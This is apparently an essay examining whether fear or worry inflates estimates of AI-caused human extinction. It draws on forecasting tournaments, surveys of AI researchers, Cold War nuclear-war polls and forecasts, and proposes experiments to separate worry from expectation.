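Probabilities allow a cleaner comparison than risk ratings. The best-known one comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which involved 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Over four months, participants made forecasts, debated them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their figures. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for the chance that AI causes human extinction, defined as a population below 5,000:

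| By | Superforecasters (88 people) | AI experts (29 people) | How many times higher the experts were |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The public, represented by graduates whom the institute surveyed separately, gave a median of 2% for 2100. Their median was much lower when they answered in odds, but in percentages it was closer to the experts' median than the superforecasters' was. This doesn't fit well with the idea that laypeople are fearful and specialists are calm.

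The ratios in the last column fall steeply, as they would if the experts expected dangerous AI to arrive sooner than the superforecasters did. If fear multiplied the experts' figures by a fixed amount, the ratios should be roughly constant. The 2030 ratio deserves little weight, though, because a superforecaster who writes 0.0001% may only mean "practically never".

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the institute also asked participants to predict each other's answers and rewarded those who came closest. Participants who were good at this tended to give lower estimates of extinction. Among the AI experts in the top fifth, the median for 2100 was 0.24%, but there were only five of them. Superforecasters did better than experts overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts together. Predicting a group's answers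 is also a different skill from judging whether those answers are right.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side of the debate moved the other much, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when the question was too distant for the outcome to embarrass them. They cite as evidence that the participants most concerned about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These participants also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts.

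Feelings could influence a forecast most under the same conditions. But someone who calmly expects dangerous AI in the 2060s would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100, so the pattern doesn't show that feelings were involved.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in 2023 with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group's median for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20% and the sceptical group's was 0.12%. Again, neither group changed its estimate much. The groups were far closer on whether AI would do humanity severe harm, such as a major fall in population, within the next thousand years. The sceptics gave this a 30% chance and the concerned group gave it 40%.

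### Feeling, or something else?

Feelings could have raised the experts' estimates, lowered the superforecasters', or both. They seem unlikely to have lowered the superforecasters' estimates. People who give low estimates because they can't bear to think about a disaster should also avoid the thought when answering other questions, but these superforecasters didn't. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among threats to humanity, they gave AI the largest share, as the experts did.

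A newer survey by the Forecasting Research Institute also found that superforecasters expect serious harm from AI. In May and June 2026, it asked for the probability that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion of damage. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median estimates of 70% from superforecasters, 62% from experts and 35% from the public. Superforecasters give very low figures only when asked about the death of nearly everyone.

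It is harder to tell whether feelings raised the experts' figures. In a small experiment for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field randomly gave participants one of four passages to read. One was a vivid, emotional account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and another was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. The emotional passage changed people's views no more than the article did. But only 87 people completed this stage, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The effect of five minutes of reading is also a poor guide to the effect of years of worry.

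#### Knowledge

Even if experts know more, that may explain little of their concern. In Field's survey, participants who knew about instrumental convergence were more concerned, but this link accounted for only about 5% of the differences in people's views. The most concerned participants were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, so it matters which kind of knowledge one counts.

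The tournament is a better test because it gave each side four months to tell the other what it knew. Each team also summarized its members' main arguments. If superforecasters had given low figures because they hadn't heard the case for concern, the gap should have narrowed. Experts may have a sense of where the technology is heading that they can't convey in a debate, but an outsider can't easily tell that sense from a feeling.

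Experts' estimates depend partly on how fast they expect AI to progress. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress was slow up to 2030, and a 10% chance if it was rapid. Two people with the same temperament could therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of five because they expect different rates of progress.

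An earlier attempt to measure this was less successful. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, up from the 0.225% the same people had given for extinction caused by AI, and AI experts gave 6%, up from 2%. Hadshar takes this as a sign of how much the estimates depend on timing. But the new question asked about human extinction without specifying that AI would cause it. The tournament's superforecasters and experts had already given 1% and 6% for extinction from any cause, so the increases may come from the change of question.

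#### Selection

People who think AI could kill everyone are more likely to make a career of studying the danger. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This self-selection should be even stronger among people who lead the field. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. Some of the gap between that 25% and the tournament's 3% exists because the summit figure includes disempowerment, since at least one attendee put extinction alone below 10%.

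Selection into the field makes a high average estimate among AI safety specialists weak evidence that studying the subject raises people's estimates. Selection alone doesn't make those estimates wrong. Seismologists presumably take earthquakes more seriously than most people do, and some of them chose the subject for that reason.

Surveys of AI researchers in general have a different selection problem, because most of the people invited don't reply. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take the 2023 AI Impacts survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If other sceptics did the same, the survey's median of 5% is too high. Researchers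 who found the subject too upsetting to think about may also have declined, and nobody knows how their answers would have changed the result.

#### Base rates

Superforecasters usually begin with a base rate, which is how often something of the same kind has happened before. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner describe this habit as one of the main reasons for their accuracy. Humans have never gone extinct, so an estimate of extinction from AI made this way starts very low, and any increase has to come from specific arguments about AI.

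How far they pull it depends on how a forecaster combines the two. Suppose that a base rate suggests 0.01%, the arguments about AI suggest 10%, and a forecaster finds both equally persuasive. An ordinary average gives about 5%. Someone who thinks in multiples, and goes halfway from 0.01% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, gets

√(0.0001 × 0.1) ≈ 0.0032

or about 0.3%. The first answer is close to what AI researchers say and the second is close to what superforecasters say, although these two people agree about everything except how to average. I­t would take very little fear, or none at all, to produce a gap as large as the tournament's.

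Base rates and selection therefore explain the gap between experts and superforecasters at least as well as feelings do, and differing expectations about the pace of AI explain why the gap narrows over time. Worry may also contribute, but to find out, researchers would have to measure how worried the experts were.

### What AI researchers worry about

Almost nobody has measured worry among experts. Baron and colleagues did so with professional risk analysts, but their survey was not about AI. The closest study on AI is a survey of 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024, which included the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, sorted the 3,718 answers by topic.

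| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3% |

These answers are hard to reconcile with the old claim that experts equate risk with expected deaths. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe. Even if only a fifth of that were extinction, a 1% chance would mean about 80 million expected deaths, far more than anyone expects from misinformation. Researchers who believed such figures and ranked their worries by expected deaths should have put extinction at the top. Either most of them don't believe the figures, or their worries depend on something else, such as the problems they already see.

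The comparison is loose because the two surveys questioned different people and had different critics. O'Donovan and colleagues think the 2023 survey was wrong to ask for probabilities, because doing so treats researchers as having special access to the future. Their own question is limited too, because it records what a person worries about most but not how much they worry. Someone could worry a great deal about extinction and still answer "misinformation" because it seems more urgent. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's title, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*, goes further than a question about people's single greatest worry allows.

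So few researchers in the survey have extinction as their main worry that persistent worry about it probably didn't lead the typical respondent in 2023 to answer 5%, though a passing feeling might have.

O'Donovan and colleagues also compared researchers with the British public. Only 9% of researchers thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. But when both groups chose from a list of possible harms, they agreed on the top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They differed more about AI's benefits. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could not improve people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. The affect heuristic could produce this difference, but so could the fact that researchers use AI more and know what it can do.

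Opinion among researchers may have shifted since 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Like the public's support for a pause, their support doesn't measure how likely they think a catastrophe is.

No published survey seems to have recorded both the probability AI researchers give to extinction and how much they worry about it, so it is a guess to claim either that fear raises their estimates or that they are too detached to be afraid.

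### Who saw the progress coming?

Superforecasters earned their name on questions that were later scored, but their record on AI is much less impressive. That weakens the case for preferring their 0.38% to the experts' 3%. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts came closer but still expected too little, and company leaders expected slightly too much.

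The tournament's short-run questions produced a similar result. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025.

People with high estimates of catastrophe have not been bad forecasters of AI either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of mostly junior AI professionals, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. Their median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasters for 2025 were about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue, but they overestimated how prominent AI would become in the public's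 mind. The tournament's most concerned participants made a similar mistake when they overestimated other people's estimates of AI risk.

Experts have also been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Results published soon after the survey closed suggested that this was a substantial underestimate.

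These errors matter for extinction because one of the main arguments for low figures in the tournament was that sufficiently advanced AI might not arrive in time. Those doubts now look excessive. In the 2026 survey, experts' estimates of an AI catastrophe were five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. Multiplying the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by five would give 1.9%, which is still below the 3% that experts gave in 2022. Even that increase is probably too large, since the original figure already allowed for some chance of rapid progress. The experts underestimated progress too, so their figure might also have to rise.

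The other main argument for low figures was that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. The speed of progress in mathematics and programming barely tests that argument, so a superforecaster could be right about extinction despite having been badly wrong about the Olympiad.

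## What do Cold War estimates of nuclear war show?

Nobody can score the tournament's 2100 forecasts for another 74 years. Cold War estimates of nuclear war are easier to check, because many of their deadlines have passed without one. Fear may have inflated these estimates, but some of the best-known were warnings about what would happen if governments didn't change course, and decades of peace are weaker evidence against a forecast of war than they seem.

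### Warnings with conditions attached

In 1960 the British novelist C. P. Snow, who had trained as a scientist, told American scientists that they faced a choice between a risk and a certainty. He stated the certainty in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*: "Within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off."

A single accident by 1970 would have fulfilled this prediction, even without a nuclear war. Snow also applied it to only one of two possible futures. In that one, the superpowers fail to agree on a ban on nuclear tests, their arms race accelerates, and China and several other countries have bombs within six years. In the other, governments restrict their weapons, starting with a test ban, and face "a finite risk".

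Neither future fully came about. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they went on testing underground and the arms race continued. China exploded its first bomb in 1964, but few other countries followed. Snow's condition was only partly met, so we can't simply call the forecast wrong.

His reasoning still looks poor. He called a test ban a mere "token" beginning, and a token step could hardly have turned certain disaster into safety. He also argued that if enough countries hold enough weapons, some will eventually go off. That may be true, but it doesn't show that any will go off within ten years. At a risk of 2% a year, an explosion would take about 148 years to become 95% likely. Reaching 95% within ten years would require a risk of about 26% a year.

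President Kennedy's best-known estimate covered only the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy later said that the odds of the Soviet Union going to war had seemed to him then to be between one in three and even. A 2007 Harvard Gazette article attributes the same range to historians judging in hindsight. They were probably repeating Kennedy's figure, in which case the two sources report a single estimate.

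Kennedy's estimate is also a recollection. He gave it after the crisis had ended well and his approval rating had risen from 61% to 74%, so he had some reason to remember the danger as large. His caution during the crisis is consistent with a high estimate, but a president who put the chance of nuclear war at 2% might have been just as careful.

Other warnings had no deadline. Humphry (1982) quotes President Carter as saying in his farewell address of January 1981 that it was "now only a matter of time" before madness or miscalculation unleashed nuclear weapons. Carter actually said it "may only be" a matter of time. The misquotation turns a possibility into a forecast, but no number of peaceful years could refute either version.

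### What Americans expected

Mueller (1979) recounts in *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* that pollsters asked the American public about world war some 200 times from 1944 onwards. They usually asked whether people expected one within a certain number of years. The results are therefore shares of people who said yes, not probabilities. If 50% of people say they expect war, each of those people may think it only slightly more likely than not.

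Gallup's five-year question shows the changes most clearly. *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith, 2003) reports these figures.

| Date | Expected a world war within five years | What had recently happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 1951 | 76% | China had entered the Korean War |
| August 1959 | 19% | The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had agreed to visit America |
| July 1960 | 47% | The Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane |
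| September 1961 | 53% | East Germany had begun building the Berlin Wall |
| April 1963 | 24% | The superpowers had settled the Cuban missile crisis |

To find out why the answers varied, Mueller compared 160 poll results from 1947 to 1963 with how prominently the front page of the *New York Times* reported hostile and conciliatory acts by each side. The length of the period each question covered explained 70% of the variation between polls. Adding the news coverage and the Korean War raised this to 90%.

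Expectations of war depended most on hostile acts in the previous two months, and Western hostile acts in the last ten days had an extra effect. Soviet peace gestures reduced expectations only if the gestures continued for several months. In the short run, they were associated with slightly higher expectations of war, presumably because Americans distrusted them.

A poll was under way when China entered the Korean War in November 1950. Among people interviewed from 24 to 27 November, 37% expected a world war within two years. Among those interviewed over the next five days, 58% did. The share who expected one within ten years rose less, from 73% to 82%. This roughly fits the explanation that people thought a war they already expected would come sooner. General gloom would not obviously have raised the two-year figure more, though the ten-year figure also had less room to rise.

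The answers of Americans with more schooling depended more on how far ahead they were asked to look. Mueller estimated that 8% of college-educated people typically expected a world war within two years and 65% within fifty, compared with 24% and 61% of people who had only attended grade school. The two groups were about equally pessimistic about the long run, so a pollster who asked only about the next two years would have wrongly concluded that educated people were optimists.

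The share of people who said they expected war depended heavily on the wording of the question. In the 1940s, when one pollster offered "a fairly good chance to avoid" another big war as an alternative answer, fewer people expected war within 25 or 30 years than normally expected it within ten. Mueller concluded that the polls can show whether the number of people who believed war was imminent was rising or falling, but not how many really believed it.

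Temperament seems to have mattered too. People who expected war also tended to expect an economic depression and the failure of peace talks. A person's outlook could even outweigh their politics. Optimists about war tended to oppose using the hydrogen bomb, yet they were inclined to think that its existence made war less likely. Rising unemployment didn't make the public as a whole expect war, so the link between pessimism about the economy and pessimism about war looks more like a lasting difference between people, as with trait anxiety, than like bad economic news affecting judgments about war.

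### Danger or headlines?

A real crisis increases both the danger of war and the amount of news about it, so Mueller's results could reflect a public responding to either. To tell which, we need times when the danger was greater or smaller than people would have gathered from the news. Historians now know enough about 1962 and 1983 for us to try this.

At the height of the Cuban missile crisis, no national poll asked how likely war was. The best substitute is a survey by the National Opinion Research Center, which interviewed 547 people in two Illinois communities between 27 October and 4 November 1962. It had questioned the same people in the spring. According to Smith, 65% had thought about the atomic bomb or fallout in the previous week, compared with just over a quarter in the spring. But their average score on a scale of negative feelings barely changed, from 5.7 to 5.8, and fewer had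 been thinking about death.

Only 38% expected a war within the next few years, and more thought the Cuban situation had reduced the chance of war with Russia (45%) than thought it had increased it (28%). The timing may explain this apparent calm. Kennedy and Khrushchev reached their settlement on 28 October, the second day of interviewing, so most participants probably answered after the worst was over.

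Participants from both sides later revealed that the danger had been greater than Americans knew. The Soviet Union had nine tactical nuclear missiles in Cuba to use against an American invasion. According to the Harvard Gazette, its field commanders had authority to fire them without further orders from Moscow. Most of Kennedy's advisers had urged him to bomb the missile sites and then invade. Kennedy's estimate can hardly have included a danger he didn't know about, but he also couldn't know how willing Khrushchev was to back down.

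In September 1962, a month before the Cuban missile crisis, 51% of Americans polled by Gallup said that sending troops to overthrow Fidel Castro would probably cause an all-out war with Russia. Of that group, 19% favoured an invasion, compared with 36% of those who thought such a war unlikely. The majority's forecast looks good in retrospect, but it was never tested because Kennedy didn't invade.

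By April 1963 only 5% expected a world war within a year, the lowest figure of the 1950s and 1960s. Some danger remained after the settlement. Coleman's *The Missiles of November, December, January, February* describes the CIA director warning Kennedy three weeks later that Cuba still had short-range Soviet missiles. But both leaders had backed away from war, so the public had fairly good reason to feel safer.

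In 1983, by contrast, hardly anyone in the West knew about the most alarming events. On 26 September a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. In November, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet forces went on alert. Historians still disagree about how close this came to war.

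Americans nonetheless became much gloomier. In a Gallup poll from 11 November to 4 December 1983, 55% expected the next year to be full of international discord, up from 32% a year earlier. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (1993) reports that at the end of 1983, 52% thought there was at least a 50% chance of world war within ten years. By 1989 the figure was 29%.

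That autumn Americans had read about the Soviet Union shooting down a Korean airliner and about new American missiles arriving in Europe, though they didn't know about Petrov's false alarm. The hostility behind these events also made Soviet leaders more likely to mistake an exercise or a faulty signal for an attack. People could therefore judge correctly that the danger had risen without knowing about its most serious form.

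Public attention was a worse guide over longer periods. After 1963, pollsters almost stopped asking about world war. The historian Spencer Weart says in Discover's *Nuclear Anxiety is Nothing New. Here's How to Handle It* that fear of nuclear weapons then "went off a cliff". Yet the Soviet arsenal grew roughly tenfold between 1963 and the mid-1980s. People were right to relax if the danger depended mainly on relations between the superpowers, which had improved, but not if it depended mainly on how many weapons could go off by accident, because that number was growing.

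### A frightening film

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and its aftermath. The film could frighten viewers but gave them little new information about how likely an attack was, so it offers a rough test of whether fear raises people's probability estimates.

Dozens of researchers studied the film's effects, and Fiske (1986) reviews their work in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*. People thought about nuclear war more for several weeks, whether or not they had watched the film, probably because the media discussed it so much. Some viewers felt more worried, and people became more pessimistic about their chances of surviving a war. But the film had essentially no effect on how likely they thought a war was.

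This counts against the idea that any increase in fear pushes up a stated probability. The evidence is less controlled than a laboratory experiment, because people chose whether to watch and the publicity also reached those who didn't. The increases in worry also varied between studies. Johnson and Tversky's sad stories raised people's estimates of everyday risks, but most Americans had been hearing about nuclear war for decades and may have had firmer views about it.

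Survivalists, who stored food and built shelters, rated nuclear war as relatively probable but did not say they were worried. Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw found in 1983 that survivalists thought a nuclear war could not be prevented but that they could live through one. Antinuclear activists thought war could be prevented but not survived. They sometimes reported more worry than other people. In Tyler and McGraw's study they also gave war a higher probability, though Fiske cites her own survey as a contrary result.

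Teenagers' answers showed a similar split. Powell, in a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, describes a study by Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman of American high school seniors surveyed between 1975 and 1984. Diamond and Bachman found that what people had called "nuclear anxiety" was two things with different patterns of answers: how often students worried about nuclear war, and a despairing belief that annihilation was coming.

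Ordinary adults seldom worried about nuclear war, although they gave it a high probability and didn't expect to survive it. On average, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at one-third, and people in Chicago put it at one-half. Fiske compares the average American to a friend with cancer who has a one-third chance of dying from it, seldom thinks about it and carries on as normal.

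Psychic numbing might explain this calm, but there are less dramatic explanations. A one-third chance over 40 years is only about 1% a year, and people may get used to a risk of that size when they think they can't reduce it. Fiske reports that activists, unlike most people, believed that citizens could help prevent a war. Many people may also have said "one-third" without really expecting war.

Savings data offer a partial check on whether people expected nuclear war or only worried about it. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* used telephone surveys from 1990 and found that people who expressed more fear about the likelihood of nuclear war were less likely to be saving money. The link remained after the analysis accounted for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. At least some of these people seem to have behaved as if the future were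 less certain, much as Ruth did when she cut her pension contributions. But the measure combined fear with likelihood, so we can't tell which was linked to lower saving.

More recent research has done little to separate worry from expectation. In *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found 256 suitable studies published since the Cold War. They distinguish beliefs about the likelihood of war from feelings such as worry, and conclude that the field still consists largely of scattered, one-off studies.

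### Why 45 years of peace refute so little

Suppose that the chance of nuclear war was 2% in every year from 1945 to 1990. The probability of getting through all 45 years without one was then

0.98⁴⁵ ≈ 0.40

so peace would have been only slightly less likely than war. Someone who gave 2% every year had no reason to be astonished when the Cold War ended quietly, and we have no good reason to call them wrong.

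Forty-five years of peace favour lower estimates, but only a little. If the risk was only 0.1% a year, the probability of that much peace was about 96%. A reader who initially found 0.1% and 2% equally plausible should now favour the lower figure by about 70 to 30.

#### Survivorship

The shift should perhaps be smaller still. If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count the peaceful years, so people who look back will always find that humanity survived. Philosophers disagree about whether to correct for this, but the correction is small unless nuclear war would probably have caused extinction. Suppose that one nuclear war in ten would have left no survivors. At 2% a year, the share of possible histories with no war is 40%. Among the histories that still contain people, it is

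0.40 / (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.9) ≈ 0.43

which is hardly different. For extinction itself the problem is much worse, because every history with anyone left to look back is one in which it didn't happen.

#### Near misses

Incidents such as Petrov's false alarm show that warning systems fail, but also that people sometimes catch the failure. How lucky the world was depends on the chance that each incident would have led to war. If there were 20 serious incidents and each had a 10% chance, the probability of avoiding war was 12%. If each had a 1% chance, it was 82%. A long list of near misses that ended peacefully is therefore some evidence that most of them didn't come very close to war, although one or two could have.

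Kennedy's odds are easily consistent with the absence of nuclear war, since a crisis with a one-in-three chance of war ends peacefully two times in three. Even if 1962 and 1983 had both been that dangerous, the chance of surviving both would have been about 44%.

#### Warnings that work

A warning may also fail as a forecast because people acted on it. The test ban that Snow wanted came three years after his speech, and frightened scientists and voters may have helped bring it about, though the missile crisis probably did more. Either way, fear could have reduced the danger even while it made people overestimate it.

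This defence is unconvincing if a forecaster can use it after any failure. It is more persuasive when the forecaster named the condition beforehand, as Snow did, and when the change was large enough to matter. A limited test ban might have reduced the risk of war somewhat, but it can't explain why something forecast as nearly certain did not happen while both arsenals were growing.

#### The estimates that did badly

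The table compares several estimates by the probability each gave to what happened. A low number in the last column counts against the estimate.

| Estimate of the chance of war | Period without war | Probability it gave to peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 45 years | 96% |
| Between one in three and even, for one crisis | October 1962 | 50% to 67% |
| 2% a year | 45 years | 40% |
| 50% in each decade | Four decades | 6% |
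| 95% within a decade | One decade | 5% |
| 95% in each decade | Four decades | About 1 in 160,000 |

Even one decade without nuclear war is strong evidence against a forecast that war was nearly certain in that time. A reader who in 1960 thought two estimates equally likely to be right, a 95% chance of nuclear war by 1970 and a 2% risk each year, should have favoured the second by about 94 to 6 once 1970 arrived without a war. This applies to anyone who repeated Snow's forecast without his conditions.

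The worst forecasters were people who expected a world war within five years in 1951 and kept expecting one for the next decade or more. Gallup questioned different people in each poll, so nobody knows how many did this. The 52% of Americans who gave world war at least an even chance in 1983 did less badly. Those who said exactly 50% gave peace the same chance, and a single miss at those odds is weak evidence that they forecast badly.

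## How could one separate worry from expectation in an AI extinction estimate?

The Cold War forecasts had deadlines, so the passing years could at least count as evidence against the gloomiest of them. A researcher who wants to know how much of Ruth's 10% estimate for extinction is worry needs another method. The researcher could look for something that changes her worry but not her evidence about AI, or her evidence but not her worry.

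### A simple model

It is easier to describe the problem with log-odds than with percentages. A 2% chance means odds of 2 to 98, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is about −3.89. An event with a 50% chance has log-odds of zero, and less likely events have negative log-odds. The number a person states can then be modelled as a sum:

log-odds of stated probability = constant + a × (log-odds of expectation) + b × worry + format + error

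The weights a and b measure how strongly the answer depends on expectation and on worry, respectively. The constant covers any tendency to answer high or low, and the format term covers the effect of asking for percentages, odds or a choice from a list. The error term covers whatever would change if the pollster asked the same question again the next day.

Suppose Ruth expects extinction with probability 2%, a is 1, worry adds 1 to the log-odds, and the other terms are zero. Her log-odds rise from −3.89 to −2.89, so she reports about 5.3%. Adding 1 to the log-odds always multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so the same worry would raise 0.01% to 0.027% and 50% to 73%. Worry would have to add 1.7 to raise her estimate from 2% to 10%. If someone copes with fear by playing down the danger, b is negative, and a worry term of −1 would lower 2% to 0.7%.

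A low value of a can also produce a high figure. If Ruth never worried but avoided the ends of any scale, so that a was 0.5, she would report her 2% as 12.5%.

The weight b measures only how much worry directly changes the number Ruth reports. If worry has changed what she believes, that effect is already part of her expectation, and b could be zero. A complete model would need a second equation for what she would have expected if she had been calm.

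### Two populations with the same survey results

A pollster can record stated probabilities and worry, but not expectations, and so cannot recover the weights from the correlation between stated probability and worry. Two invented populations show why. In both, a is 1, and format and error have no effect.

| | Expectation causes worry | Worry raises the number |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of expectations (standard deviation, in log-odds) | 2 | 1.73 |
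| Effect of one more unit of expectation on worry | 0.25 standard deviations | None |
| Effect of one standard deviation of worry on the stated log-odds | None | 1 |
| Spread of stated probabilities (log-odds) | 2 | 2 |
| Correlation between worry and stated log-odds | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If expectations and worry follow bell curves, the pollster's data from the two populations would look identical. Calming everyone would not change the stated probabilities in the first population, but in the second, a person whose worry fell by one standard deviation would lower their estimate from 5.3% to 2%. Any mixture of the two populations would fit the data equally well, and a larger sample would only make the estimate of 0.5 more precise.

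Real surveys also have difficulty separating worry from expectation. For example, PsyPost's *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* reports that people who are less neurotic and less lonely take a more favourable view of AI's large-scale impact.

### Changing the mood

The most direct way to separate worry from expectation is to manipulate people's feelings in an experiment, as Johnson and Tversky did with sad stories. A researcher could show a randomly chosen half of the participants a distressing film about a climbing accident, then ask everyone for the probability of extinction by AI. If those who saw the film gave higher probabilities, it would show that feeling had raised their estimates.

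A higher estimate after the film wouldn't show whether people came to believe that figure or merely said it. If the film has no effect, it may have been too mild.

The researcher could then remind some participants that the film may have upset them. If their estimates fall back, they had been treating their distress as information about AI. But the reminder might also sound like a hint that their answers were too high. To check this, the researcher could give the same reminder to people who saw a dull film. Their estimates should not change unless they take it as a hint. The reminder can't remove worry that comes from AI itself.

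### Changing the question

Another approach is to ask about two events that are backed by the same evidence but arouse different amounts of dread. The experiment with poisoned and sour apples did this using coloured cells. For AI, a researcher could ask two groups for the chance that a model will be able to design a working virus from scratch by 2030. One group would read that this could lead to new gene therapies, and the other that it could lead to a pandemic. Both groups would be judging the same technical achievement, so their probabilities should be the same.

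A higher figure from the second group would show that the consequences had affected the estimate, but not that fear was responsible, because people may calmly adjust an estimate towards the less harmful mistake. They may also assume that companies would try harder to prevent a dangerous ability than a useful one, which would lower the second group's answers and could hide an effect of fear.

Asking in several formats helps to show whether worry has changed what Ruth expects or only how she uses a percentage scale. If it has changed her expectation, she should give a higher answer than before whether she answers in percentages, in odds or by comparing extinction with other events. If it has changed only how she uses percentages, the effect should shrink or disappear when she is asked whether extinction by AI is more or less likely than rolling two sixes (about 2.8%). However, format alone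 can change the median answer by a factor of hundreds of thousands, so a study needs many participants to detect the effect of worry as well. Worry might well also affect answers in every format in the same way without changing what she believes.

A researcher could also break the estimate into steps. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will surpass people at everything by 2036, a 20% chance that people would then lose control of it, and a 25% chance that this would kill everyone. Multiplying these gives a 2% chance of extinction. If she has just put the overall chance at 10%, one explanation is that the phrase "kill all humans" frightened her into giving a higher number than her own reasoning supports. Another is that she was also counting routes to extinction that the three steps leave out.

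Splitting the question into steps doesn't remove worry, however, and can increase its effect. If worry adds 1 to the log-odds at each step, Ruth's answers become 64%, 40% and 48%, and their product is about 12%. The same worry applied once, to the whole question, would have given 5.3%. For the same reason, a forecaster who understates the probability of each step would end up with an estimate that is far too low.

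Much therefore depends on which steps people choose. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and turned their reasoning into 75 forecasting questions. A question is useful in such a tree if its answer would change the final estimate. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) illustrates this by contrasting a test of whether AI can program well with a question about whether the Red Sox will win the World Series. If Ruth can't name any event in the next few years that would move her from 10%, her figure may not depend much on reasons. The same applies to someone who can't be moved from zero.

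### What people do with their money

People's actions may reveal their expectations better than their words. *You can't really bet on doom* repeats the psychologist Paul Bloom's story about a computer science professor who told a festival audience that there was a 99% chance that AI would make humanity extinct within about ten years. Bloom asked him whether he was saving for retirement and for his children's education.

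That is a fair test of 99%, but it would be nearly useless for 10%. Suppose a lender offers Ruth £100 now, to be paid back in ten years if anyone is still alive. At 4% interest she would normally owe £148. If she expects extinction with probability q, she should be willing to promise up to

£148 / (1 − q)

which is £151 at 2%, £164 at 10% and £14,800 at 99%. The professor should jump at terms that nobody else would accept. But the £13 between Ruth's two possible expectations is less than the £15 that one extra point of interest would add to an ordinary loan.

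Savings are also hard to interpret because people change them for many reasons. In theory, expecting extinction should make people save less. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) finds that extinction risk always makes people more impatient, since it is better to consume before the disaster than to save for a time that may not come. But in the Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026), which questioned a panel of about 1,300 American household heads in December 2024 and December 2025, workers worried about losing their jobs to AI also expected to save less, although that worry could be a reason to save more. The Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* suggests that the effect depends on workers' circumstances, including how well off they are. Someone who cuts their pension contributions may therefore expect extinction, a job loss or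 a larger food bill.

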